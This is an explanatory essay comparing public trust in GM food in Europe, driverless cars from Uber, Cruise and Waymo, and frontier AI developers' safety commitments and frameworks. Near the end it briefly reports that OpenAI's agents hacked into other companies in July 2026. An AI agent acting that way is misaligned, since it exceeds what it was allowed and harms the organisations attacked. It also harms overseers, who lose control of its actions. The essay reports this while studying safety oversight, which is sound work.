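Genetically modified (GM) food lost its place in European shops although nobody has shown that eating it made anyone ill, whereas the chemical industry's reputation suffered after a leak that killed thousands of people. GM crops carry genes that scientists have added or altered, usually with the recombinant DNA methods that had worried the biologists at Asilomar. By 1990 European law required companies to get permission before testing or selling them. *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001) reports that many people in industry and the European Commission, the EU's executive, hoped these cautious rules would prevent public opposition.

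### Beef, then soya

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease that spread through British herds in the 1980s. Ministers said for years that beef was safe. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that ten people had developed a new form of a fatal human brain disease and that BSE was the most likely cause. The new disease killed more than 170 people in Britain.

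An official inquiry concluded in 2000 that the government had not lied. Ministers had believed the risk to people was remote, and they had worried so much about causing a panic that they gave more reassurance than the evidence justified.

Two weeks after Dorrell's statement, the Commission approved imports of soya that the American company Monsanto had modified to survive its own weedkiller. The first shipments arrived in November 1996. Exporters had mixed the modified beans with ordinary ones, and soya goes into many processed foods, so shoppers could not tell which products contained it. Greenpeace began a Europe-wide campaign, and the French newspaper Libération warned of "mad soya". In December the Commission decided to approve an insect-resistant maize as well, although only one member state, France, had voted for it.

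British shoppers had meanwhile been buying another GM food without complaint. Two supermarket chains sold a paste made from a tomato that the company Zeneca had modified. They labelled it clearly and charged less than for ordinary paste. It was still selling well at the end of 1996, months after the news about beef.

### Supermarkets and governments withdraw

In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Scotland, said on television that genetically modified (GM) potatoes had apparently harmed laboratory rats. The institute suspended him. No company was selling the potatoes, and the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, later judged the experiments flawed. But in February 1999 a group of scientists from several countries protested against Pusztai's treatment, and GM food then stayed in the news for months. Even people who doubted the rat experiments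 could object that an institution had apparently silenced a scientist for raising an alarm.

By July 1999, three large British supermarkets had responded to many calls from customers by removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products, and then all GM products from their shelves. Most other big food retailers followed. Zeneca's tomato paste disappeared too, although the company had given shoppers the choice that critics accused Monsanto of denying them. This was the kind of spillover that Barnett and King measured in the chemical industry, but no accident had caused it.

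In June 1999 ministers from France, Italy, Greece, Denmark and Luxembourg also declared that they would suspend new approvals. The EU issued none between April 1998 and May 2004, when the Commission allowed imports of a modified sweetcorn. By then the EU had brought in stricter rules on labelling and on tracing GM ingredients from farm to shop.

In the Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, support for GM food among Britons with a definite opinion fell from about two-thirds in 1996 to just under half in 1999, then recovered to over 60 per cent in 2002. In France it fell from just over half to about a third and did not recover. Sakellaris, Torgersen and colleagues report in *Biotechnology and the European public* that Europeans still favoured medical uses of the same technology. In the European Commission's *Europeans, science and technology* (2001), 95 per cent of people wanted the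 right to choose whether to eat GM food, and 71 per cent did not want such food.

### What people asked in focus groups

Between September 1998 and late 1999, Marris and colleagues held discussions with 55 groups of ordinary citizens in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain for PABE, a project funded by the European Commission. The 432 participants included city and country people, parents of young children and churchgoers. The researchers left out farmers and anyone who worked in biotechnology, but one group in each country included people with scientific training in other fields.

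Each two-hour session began with about half an hour on food and farming in general, before the researcher mentioned genetic modification. Participants then heard a short definition, discussed particular products, and responded to typical arguments from a regulator, a company and an environmental group. The researchers also interviewed officials, company staff and campaigners about what they thought the public believed.

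The researchers heard much the same arguments in every country, even where newspapers had hardly covered the subject, although they had expected the countries to differ. Few participants were simply for or against GM food. They asked why anyone needed it, who would benefit, who had decided to develop it and who would be responsible if something went wrong. One asked of the people who created it, "what vision of the world did they have for later?"

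The participants assumed that nobody could foresee every effect of a new crop, and they distrusted officials who claimed otherwise. They did not demand zero risk, though officials and companies often complained that the public did.

Focus groups cannot show how many Europeans held these views. Participants also tended to grow more hostile as they talked, so the discussions may have made vague doubts firmer. The researchers had drawn up their list of themes beforehand, partly from an earlier British study, and it already included untrustworthy behaviour by institutions. Still, participants raised some problems themselves, such as pollen drifting between fields and insects becoming resistant, before the press in their countries had discussed them.

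### Britain holds a public debate

In 2003 the British government had to decide whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially. It promised to consider the views of ordinary people as well as its experts, according to *On evaluating the GM Nation?* (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006). The resulting debate, "GM Nation?", ran for six weeks that summer alongside separate reviews of the science and the economics. Anyone could go to one of more than 600 local meetings or fill in a questionnaire. Hagan reported in *Public debate or PR stunt?* that the government's own advisers had called the original budget of £250,000 "derisory". The final budget was about £500,000.

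According to The Independent, 54 per cent of the people who returned some 36,500 forms said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain. But these people had chosen to take part. The organisers also recruited 77 members of the public to discuss the subject in small groups, and argued that these groups showed the wider public had similar values. According to the Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*, Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend disputed this in *Nature*. The small groups were less certain than the people at the open meetings, and wanted to delay GM crops rather than ban them for good.

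Ipsos MORI's *GM Food* gives the results of a survey that began the day after the debate ended. The 1,363 respondents were chosen to represent the British population. The report also lists earlier polls.

| Date of poll | Support GM food | Neither | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1996 | 31% | 16% | 50% |
| June 1998 | 22% | 15% | 58% |
| February 2003 | 14% | 25% | 56% |
| June 2003 | 14% | 33% | 46% |
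| July to September 2003 | 13% | 39% | 36% |

The figures from before 2003 are not strictly comparable with the later ones because the wording changed. In addition, the campaigning organisations Greenpeace and GeneWatch commissioned the polls of 1996 and 1998. The fall of ten points within a few weeks in 2003 suggests that many people did not hold firm opinions.

The critics were therefore right that the debate had exaggerated outright opposition. *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making* (Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues, 2005) found considerable ambivalence alongside the opposition. But people who stopped opposing GM food did not become supporters. In the same survey, 85 per cent thought nobody knew enough about its long-term effects on health, only 19 per cent were confident that the government regulated it adequately, and 79 per cent wanted regulators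 separate from the government.

The official evaluators of the debate, Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005), concluded in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* that it had little influence, because the government set its policy with no clear input from the results. In March 2004 ministers agreed in principle to let farmers grow one genetically modified maize, under conditions. Bayer, which owned the maize, dropped the plan within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic.

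### Four explanations

Many scientists and officials blamed the public's refusal on ignorance. Critics call this the deficit model, the belief that people disagree with official positions only because they do not know the technical facts. Its defenders cited a 1999 Eurobarometer question, which asked whether it was true that ordinary tomatoes contain no genes while modified ones do. 35 per cent of Europeans believed this, another 35 per cent knew it was false, and 30 per cent said they didn't know, but Marris and colleagues often heard that 70 per cent believed it.

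The focus groups of people with scientific training raised much the same concerns as the others. The 77 recruits in "GM Nation?" had two weeks between meetings to read about the subject, and they became more convinced of some benefits, especially in medicine, but also more worried about the risks. Ignorance probably matters for the most determined opponents. Philip Fernbach and colleagues found in 2019, in surveys in the United States, France and Germany, that the strongest opponents of GM food scored worst on a test of scientific knowledge and thought they understood the subject best. But ignorance doesn't explain why so many better-informed and less certain people were uneasy.

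BSE is a more plausible cause, since modified soya arrived in the same year as the news about beef. Participants in all five countries mentioned it, but they thought it typical of how institutions handled risk rather than a shocking exception, and gave other examples, such as pesticides and polluted water. Two further facts count against BSE as the main cause. Germany had the fiercest dispute over GM crops in the EU before 1997, although BSE was mainly a British disease, and British shoppers went on buying labelled tomato paste after the government's reversal. BSE probably made later assurances less convincing, particularly when an official said there was nothing to worry about.

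Others pointed out that shoppers gained nothing from the first GM crops, which mainly helped farmers and seed companies. This explanation fits the support for medical uses and the success of a cheaper tomato paste. Marris and colleagues accept that benefits mattered but deny that people were thinking only of themselves. Their participants asked whether patients or poor countries would gain, and one joked that modification would be acceptable if tomatoes were about to die out. They also believed that companies tested medicines more carefully, and that the patients who took the risks also stood to benefit.

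Few people would have heard of the soya shipments without Greenpeace. Campaigning explains well when and where the dispute broke out, but not why people were ready to listen. Some in industry believed that campaigners and journalists had invented the whole problem. If so, people in countries with little campaigning should have had fewer doubts. Public controversy was intense in Britain and France and mild in Spain, yet the Spanish groups, all of them in Catalonia, asked the same questions.

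### Why Americans ate it

American shoppers gained no more from modified soya than Europeans did, but they still ate it. In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration decided that most GM foods needed no special approval or label. By 2004 GM varieties made up about 85 per cent of the American soya crop. In 2000 campaigners found that taco shells on sale to the public contained a modified maize that regulators had approved only for animals. The makers recalled the shells, but sales of other GM food continued.

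Many Americans did not know they were eating GM food. In a 2003 poll for the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology, only about a quarter thought they had ever eaten it. Marris and colleagues attribute the difference between the two continents largely to regulation, not to differences in what people thought of the technology. A Pew Research Center survey from 2019 and 2020 partly supports them, finding that 38 per cent of Americans thought GM food unsafe and 27 per cent thought it safe.

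As Vanclay said of mines, people who do not protest have not necessarily consented. In the same Pew survey, 62 per cent of Italians thought GM food unsafe, a far higher share than in the United States. Regulation is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since Americans had not been through anything like the BSE affair.

### New rules for edited plants

Breeders can now edit a plant's own DNA at a chosen point, often without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the law on GM crops covered edited plants too. The EU relaxed these rules on 17 June 2026, when it adopted a dedicated framework for "new genomic techniques", the official name for these methods (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, 2026).

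The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) sets out two categories of plants. The first covers plants with a limited number of changes that ordinary breeding could also have produced. Once the authorities have confirmed this, the law treats such a plant like any other. Plants with more extensive changes stay under the old rules and need a risk assessment and approval. At Parliament's request, the first category excludes plants that tolerate weedkillers or make their own insecticide, which are the traits of the soya and maize that started the dispute.

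Seeds in the first category must carry a label, but food made from them need not. The rules will apply two years after they enter into force, so from 2028 European shoppers may again buy food from altered plants without being able to tell. Critics quoted in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) accused Parliament of failing to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. Regnault-Roger and colleagues, who are more sympathetic to the technology, list patents among the remaining concerns.

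Europeans seem to worry less about GM food than they did, although the survey questions differ too much to show a trend. The share who thought the EU should not encourage GM food rose from 57 per cent in 2005 to 61 per cent in 2010. In 2019, only 27 per cent of people in a Eurobarometer survey chose GM ingredients from a list as one of their main worries about food, and only 21 per cent had heard of genome editing. By then shops had sold little GM food for twenty years, so people had less reason to think about it. Europe also imports large amounts of modified soya for animal feed, and the law does not require labels on meat, milk and eggs from animals fed on it.

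### What agreement on safety left unanswered

Scientific opinion now largely supports the companies' position that GM food is safe to eat. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences reviewed hundreds of studies and found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops on sale were riskier to eat than ordinary ones. If everyone had accepted this in 1996, people in the focus groups would have had an answer to one of their questions. They still would not have known who would profit from the soya, why the Commission could approve a maize that almost no government supported, or who would be liable if the experts were wrong. Similarly, no safety test of an AI model will address a resident's objection to a data centre's use of local water.

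An agreement among companies could have resolved only some of the public's complaints. Monsanto, the grain exporters and the food manufacturers could have kept modified soya separate and labelled it from the first shipment. This would have cost money and might have reduced sales, since some participants wanted labels so that they could boycott the products. But the companies could not have settled who makes decisions for Europe, and a private agreement on that would have made the complaint worse.

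Marris and colleagues thought institutions could regain trust only by behaving differently over a long period, for instance by admitting past errors, explaining how they weighed competing interests and punishing fraud heavily. Following this sensible advice would not have guaranteed acceptance, because people who see no need for a product may not want it even if they trust its maker completely.

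## Driverless cars: Uber, Cruise and Waymo

Unlike the first genetically modified crops, a driverless taxi offers its users an obvious benefit, and they know they are using one. But pedestrians and other drivers have no choice about sharing the road with it. Three American companies have tested or sold similar driverless cars, with very different results. An Uber test car killed a woman in 2018, and the company later left the business. Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors, lost its California permit in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a woman along a street and the company failed to tell regulators plainly what had happened. Waymo, a sister company of Google, publishes detailed crash figures that compare well with those of human drivers, yet California banned it from freeways in November 2026.

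### Uber: a death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any pedestrian crossing. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, and an employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate companies, spent 20 months on the case. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash almost second by second.

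The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a cyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that the car would hit her. But Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when braking could soften a crash but not prevent it. Uber had also set Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. The employee, who was streaming a television show on a phone, looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

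The NTSB named the employee's inattention as the probable cause but blamed Uber for making that inattention likely. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one so that it could run more cars. A camera filmed every driver, but managers rarely checked the recordings. In the roughly ten months covered by the NTSB's records, those checks caught 18 drivers breaking the company's ban on phones. Uber's driverless unit had more than 1,000 employees but no dedicated safety manager. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019) quotes the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, as saying the organisation "did not make safety the top priority".

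Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test. The company then hired experienced safety managers, put a second person back in each car, kept Volvo's braking system on and let any employee ask for a halt to testing. It also simulated the crash and found that its newer software would have braked in time. When it returned to public roads in December 2018, it kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. The NTSB thought these changes marked a real shift in the company's approach, but Uber sold the unit to a rival, Aurora, in 2020. Prosecutors never charged the company, but the car's safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation.

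### Voluntary safety reports

Uber had been testing in Arizona, which required no application for a test car with a person inside. In December 2016 California had revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company refused to apply for a permit. Uber then sent the cars to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them. The NTSB criticised Arizona for not requiring an application, and noted in November 2019 that another company could still test there as Uber had.

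The federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had invited developers to publish reports on their own safety methods, partly to build public trust. By the time of the NTSB's findings, 16 developers had done so, while 62 held permits to test in California. The reports varied widely in detail, and NHTSA did not assess them. Uber published its report more than seven months after Herzberg's death.

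Voluntary arrangements did better in Pennsylvania. The state introduced a voluntary permit after the Tempe crash, and all six developers testing there applied because they wanted the state's approval. Officials sent every application back with questions. The state could refuse a permit that companies valued, whereas NHTSA received whatever a company chose to send.

The industry also had its own voluntary standards. In 2015 SAE International, the engineers' body that sets many car standards, issued guidelines on training and supervising test drivers. In 2019 Ford, General Motors and Toyota formed a safety consortium with SAE, and the first best practice it published was about test drivers. This was a sensible response to Uber's failure, but it had no bearing on the 2023 failure of Cruise, General Motors' subsidiary, which concerned what the company told regulators.

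### Cruise: a crash in San Francisco

By the summer of 2023 Cruise was carrying paying passengers around San Francisco in driverless cars. On the evening of 2 October, a woman was crossing 5th Street at Market Street against the signal when a Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her in front of a Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped, then moved off again, dragging her about 20 feet.

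Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that a human driver would probably also have hit the woman, because she landed in the car's lane less than a second before it reached her. But it also found that an attentive driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on and dragged her.

The car drove on because of two mistakes. Just before the impact, its laser sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. The software then classified the crash as a side collision, and Cruise had programmed the car to pull over after a side collision rather than stay where it was. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error made it search for somewhere else to stop. It stopped only when its wheels began turning at different speeds, which the software took for a fault.

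### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what had gone wrong after the crash, and in January 2024 it filed the firm's findings with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi services (Cruise, 2024). The firm found that more than 100 employees, including some of those who briefed officials, knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. In those meetings Cruise played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that showed it. Poor internet connections probably spoiled the picture in three of the meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The staff assumed that officials would watch the video and ask questions.

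The Nissan had caused the accident, and Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with showing this. They gave journalists a video that ended before their own car reached the woman, and did not correct the story after they had seen the rest of the footage. The city's police, fire and transport departments watched the whole video and discussed the dragging with Cruise, and NHTSA received a copy within hours. But California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, said it had heard about the dragging from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permit.

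Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but no evidence that anyone meant to deceive them. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) adds that some employees knew about the dragging but did not tell the colleagues who had to explain the accident, and that these colleagues found out while showing the video.

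The law firm, whose clients were Cruise and General Motors, read more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, but did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length and leaves out General Motors' entirely. The report's conclusion about intent also looks generous in hindsight, because in November 2024 Cruise admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation.

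### The price of the crash and the price of the silence

The woman was severely injured. The Nissan's driver caused some of her injuries, and the Cruise car probably could not have avoided hitting her too, but Cruise's software was to blame for the dragging. By not telling regulators about the dragging, Cruise kept them from judging whether its other cars on the road might do the same. Cruise later recalled all 950 of its cars to change the software.

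All three of the government penalties were for what Cruise had reported, not for how its car had driven.

| Authority | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million | Leaving the dragging out of crash reports |
| Federal prosecutors | $500,000 | Submitting a false report |

Fortune (2024) reported that the state commission could have fined Cruise $1.5 million and that Cruise had offered $75,000. Even the larger fine would have been trivial to General Motors, which spent more than $10 billion on the company. Losing the permit did Cruise far more damage. It stopped its driverless cars across the country, its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed nine other executives and about a quarter of its staff. It never carried passengers without a driver again. In December 2024 General Motors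 stopped funding Cruise's taxi service, citing the cost and the growing competition. Waymo had by then been able to expand for more than a year while Cruise's driverless service was suspended.

Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound", which suggests that candour would have prevented it. That is plausible but not certain, because the DMV also cited the cars' safety, and in August it had already made Cruise halve its fleet after a collision with a fire engine. Arizona had suspended Uber without accusing it of hiding anything. But Cruise had a good defence for the first impact and lost it by not being candid. Experiments on apology and concealment can separate the effect of harm from the effect of concealing it more cleanly than a single case can.

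### Waymo's crash figures

Waymo has tried to earn trust by publishing its safety record. To the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had been in 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, while Waymo estimates that human drivers in the same areas have 3.77. The reduction is therefore

1 − (0.67 ÷ 3.77) = 0.82, or 82 per cent.

Over the whole distance, that amounts to about 180 crashes with injuries, while human drivers would have had more than 1,000. The count includes crashes that were someone else's fault and injuries to people outside the car. There were 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

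Waymo produced this analysis itself, using a method its researchers had published in peer-reviewed journals, for instance in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. But it did not choose which crashes to count, because NHTSA has required companies since 2021 to report crashes involving driverless cars, including minor ones. Waymo adds the miles its cars have driven, which outsiders need to calculate a crash rate, and lets anyone download the data and repeat the calculation.

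The human figure is less certain because it comes from police records, and NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Waymo raises the human rate to account for these. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74 per cent. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes severe enough to set off an airbag, and the reduction in those was also 82 per cent.

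Waymo also compares its cars with everyone on the road, including people who are drunk or driving old cars. A sober driver in a new car would be a harder standard. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly applies this standard by comparing Waymo's insurance claims with those for recent models. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90 per cent fewer injury claims.

Fatal crashes are too rare to compare Waymo's death rate with that of ordinary drivers. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so ordinary drivers would have been involved in only a handful of fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has covered. The figures also come from cities without much snow, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars keep to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. These limits don't make it likely that Waymo is more dangerous than the average driver on those roads, but they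 make the size of its advantage less certain than the percentages suggest.

### Off the freeways

The comparison covers only ordinary streets, because Waymo had driven too little on freeways to include them. In 2026 the company got into trouble on freeways. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a stretch of Highway 101 south of San Francisco that was closed for construction, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another driver filmed a Waymo on Interstate 280 trying to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic.

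California's DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November but did not announce the ban until the 17th. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the agency acted because cars kept entering construction zones despite the company's attempts to fix the problem. Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt on Highway 101 and that no cars had collided. It then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, which California could not have ordered. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where Waymo had offered these rides, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that this was the second such halt of the year.

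Waymo has also had to recall its cars, which usually means changing their software. It issued a recall in December 2025 after its cars drove past stopped school buses in several places. By 30 November 2026 it had issued two more safety recalls and did not yet have a fix for one of them.

A driverless car that passes a school bus or enters a construction zone usually hits nobody, so the incident does not affect crash rates. Waymo's crash rates were excellent, but nobody could have learned from them about the incidents in construction zones. To catch such problems before they cause harm, a regulator also needs reports of near misses and broken traffic rules. A frontier AI developer that wanted to publish a comparable record would face the same difficulty, and would first have to decide what to count as the equivalent of a crash and of a mile driven.

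The DMV's response was also more targeted than its response to Cruise. It stopped Waymo from doing the kind of driving its cars did badly, but let them keep driving on city streets. This gives Waymo a reason to fix the fault quickly, and the public loses less than it would under a full suspension.

### Did one company's failure spread?

AAA, the American motoring club, has asked drivers about self-driving cars in most years since 2016.

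| AAA survey | Afraid to ride in a self-driving car | Recent event |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 75% | |
| Early 2017 | About 75% | |
| Late 2017 | 63% | |
| Spring 2018 | 73% | Uber's fatal crash |
| 2022 | 55% | |
| 2023 | 68% | |
| 2024 | 66% | Cruise's collision |
| 2025 | About 60% | |

The rise in 2018 looks like the spillover that Barnett and King found among chemical companies, since most of the people who became afraid had nothing to do with Uber. But Hawkins, in *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says*, mentions another fatal crash that spring, involving a Tesla whose driver was using a system that only assists with driving. Fear also rose no higher in 2018 than it had been in early 2017, and by 2022 it was well below that level.

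The largest jump in fear came in AAA's 2023 figure, published that March, seven months before Cruise's collision. Automotive Fleet quotes Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive research, as saying he had not expected such a dramatic decline in trust. Brannon pointed to well-publicised crashes in which drivers had relied too heavily on the assistance systems in ordinary cars. If he is right, people trusted driverless taxis less because of failures in a different product. The NTSB had warned that names such as Tesla's "Autopilot" confuse people about what a car can do. Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles* reports that fear was slightly lower in the next survey, the first after the collision.

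These surveys measure whether people would be afraid to ride, not whether they trust a company or would let it operate in their town. Regulators' decisions are better evidence on that last point. California suspended Cruise but left Waymo running, and in March 2024 the utilities commission allowed Waymo to expand to Los Angeles. The public might have struggled to tell the two companies apart, but the state could because each had its own permit and crash reports. Cruise's failure therefore did not lead to a ban on every company.

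### Whether riding in one helps

People who have used the technology trust it more. In AAA's 2016 survey, drivers whose cars had some automated features were 75 per cent more likely to trust self-driving technology than drivers without them. A survey reported in Insurance Journal (2019) found a similar gap. J.D. Power, a market research company, found in 2024 that people who had ridden in a driverless taxi were far more confident in driverless cars than people who had not.

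These comparisons probably exaggerate the effect of experience, because people who already liked the idea of driverless cars were more likely to buy the features or book the taxi. A fairer test would offer free rides to a random half of a group of volunteers and survey everyone afterwards.

San Francisco gives a rough idea of how opinion changes when a whole city gets used to driverless cars. In polls for GrowSF, a local political group that favours driverless taxis, support for them rose from less than half of voters in September 2023, the month before the Cruise collision, to about two-thirds in July 2025. By then, even residents who had never booked a ride had seen thousands of them go by. Cruise's cars had also gone, so residents may have been judging a better service.

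National opinion changed much less. Between AAA's 2022 and 2025 surveys, Waymo's record grew from less than a million driverless miles to tens of millions, but fear of self-driving cars was slightly higher in the later survey. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that 13 per cent of drivers in the 2025 survey said they would trust a self-driving car, up from 9 per cent a year before. DPA's *Americans don't trust self-driving cars, says US survey* (2025) adds that 53 per cent would not ride in one. Most Americans did not live near a Waymo service, and few people read crash tables. These tables are more useful to insurers, researchers and regulators, who can check the figures and act on them.

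## What AI developers promised from 2023 to 2026, and what they kept

Anyone can compare Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. Frontier AI developers publish no equivalent figure, so outsiders mostly judge them by whether they kept their promises. Since 2023 these companies have made promises to governments, to each other and in their own policies. They agree fairly well on what precautions to take, but much less on what should make them stop.

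### Eight commitments to the White House

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

The companies promised to red-team their models, which means deliberately attacking them to find dangerous behaviour, and to share what they learned about risks. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model. A fourth promise was to reward outsiders for reporting flaws. The other four commitments, which concerned public trust, were to mark AI-generated content, report each model's abilities and limits, study harms to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

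As first written, the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so they did not cover the models people were already using. Nobody had the job of checking whether the companies complied.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting threats from insiders. They answered each question themselves for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point on a question only if its documents showed that it had done what it promised.

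OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with 13 per cent. The average was 53 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, had the six highest scores, all at least 60 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies, including Meta, scored zero.

A company that scored zero on a commitment may still have kept it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences to thieves. Some commitments were also a poor fit for the few signatories that mostly use other companies' models. A high score doesn't prove that the promise changed a company's behaviour, since OpenAI, for example, might have red-teamed its models without any promise to the White House. Wang and colleagues recommend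 that companies report on each commitment six months after making it. Without such reports, the public can't tell whether a company that publishes nothing has kept its commitments.

### From Seoul to the safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. Four more companies have joined since. The agreement went well beyond the commitments of 2023, which had not required any company to stop development or deployment.

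Twelve companies had published AI safety frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Under most of these frameworks, if tests show that a model has reached a certain ability, the company must add certain protections before it goes further. The abilities that worry companies most are helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks and automating AI research.

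| Element | Frameworks that include it | Frameworks that lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds, the abilities that call for new precautions | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards against misuse of a released model | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |

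Companies agree most on the precautions they already have commercial reasons to take. Securing a model's weights also protects the product from theft, and preventing a chatbot from helping with crimes also protects the company's business. Halting development protects the public but benefits the company much less, and a third of the frameworks set no conditions for it.

Some of what developers promised voluntarily is now required by law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and New York and the EU have introduced similar requirements. But the California law leaves each company to define its own thresholds, which differ between companies.

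### Where the agreement stops

A new model might help a novice make a known biological weapon, but no more than a rival's existing model already does. OpenAI's framework compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so this help would count in full. Meta's test is how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, and since the attacker could get the same help elsewhere, it might hardly count. If every company used Meta's test, new models could together add a great deal to the danger even if each one added almost nothing.

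Even a clear threshold can be hard to apply. In a February post on its policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, which gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are released before such studies finish.

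Companies also interpret their own thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticises OpenAI for letting its leaders override its internal safety group, and finds it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release against the executives' wishes. After OpenAI's agents hacked into other companies in July 2026, several outside experts thought that OpenAI might have crossed the "critical" threshold in its own framework, at which it had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. Only OpenAI had the authority to decide whether it had crossed the threshold, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the company had not confirmed either way.

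Developers disagree publicly about releasing model weights for anyone to download. On 24 July 2026 Microsoft organised a letter in favour of open release. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies backing it, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. The companies argued that outsiders can find flaws in an open model, and that relying on a few closed ones concentrates power. Anthropic did not sign. Three days later it said it had never called for a ban on open models, but warned that people could use powerful ones for cyberattacks or biological attacks. A safety framework works differently for an open model because the company cannot withdraw downloaded copies or make users add a new safeguard.

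None of the twelve frameworks on METR's list comes from a Chinese company. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai had still not published one, although Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu. These companies do have to follow Chinese regulations. But American developers often cite Chinese competition as a reason not to slow down, and an agreement without Chinese companies leaves that reason in place.

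### What researchers have agreed on

Scientists from China and the United States have found it easier to agree than their employers have. In April 2025 more than 100 researchers, including some from leading AI companies and from universities in both countries, met in Singapore and produced a shared research agenda. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities divides safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and keeping control of those systems once they are in use. It also identifies research that rivals could share because all of them would benefit.

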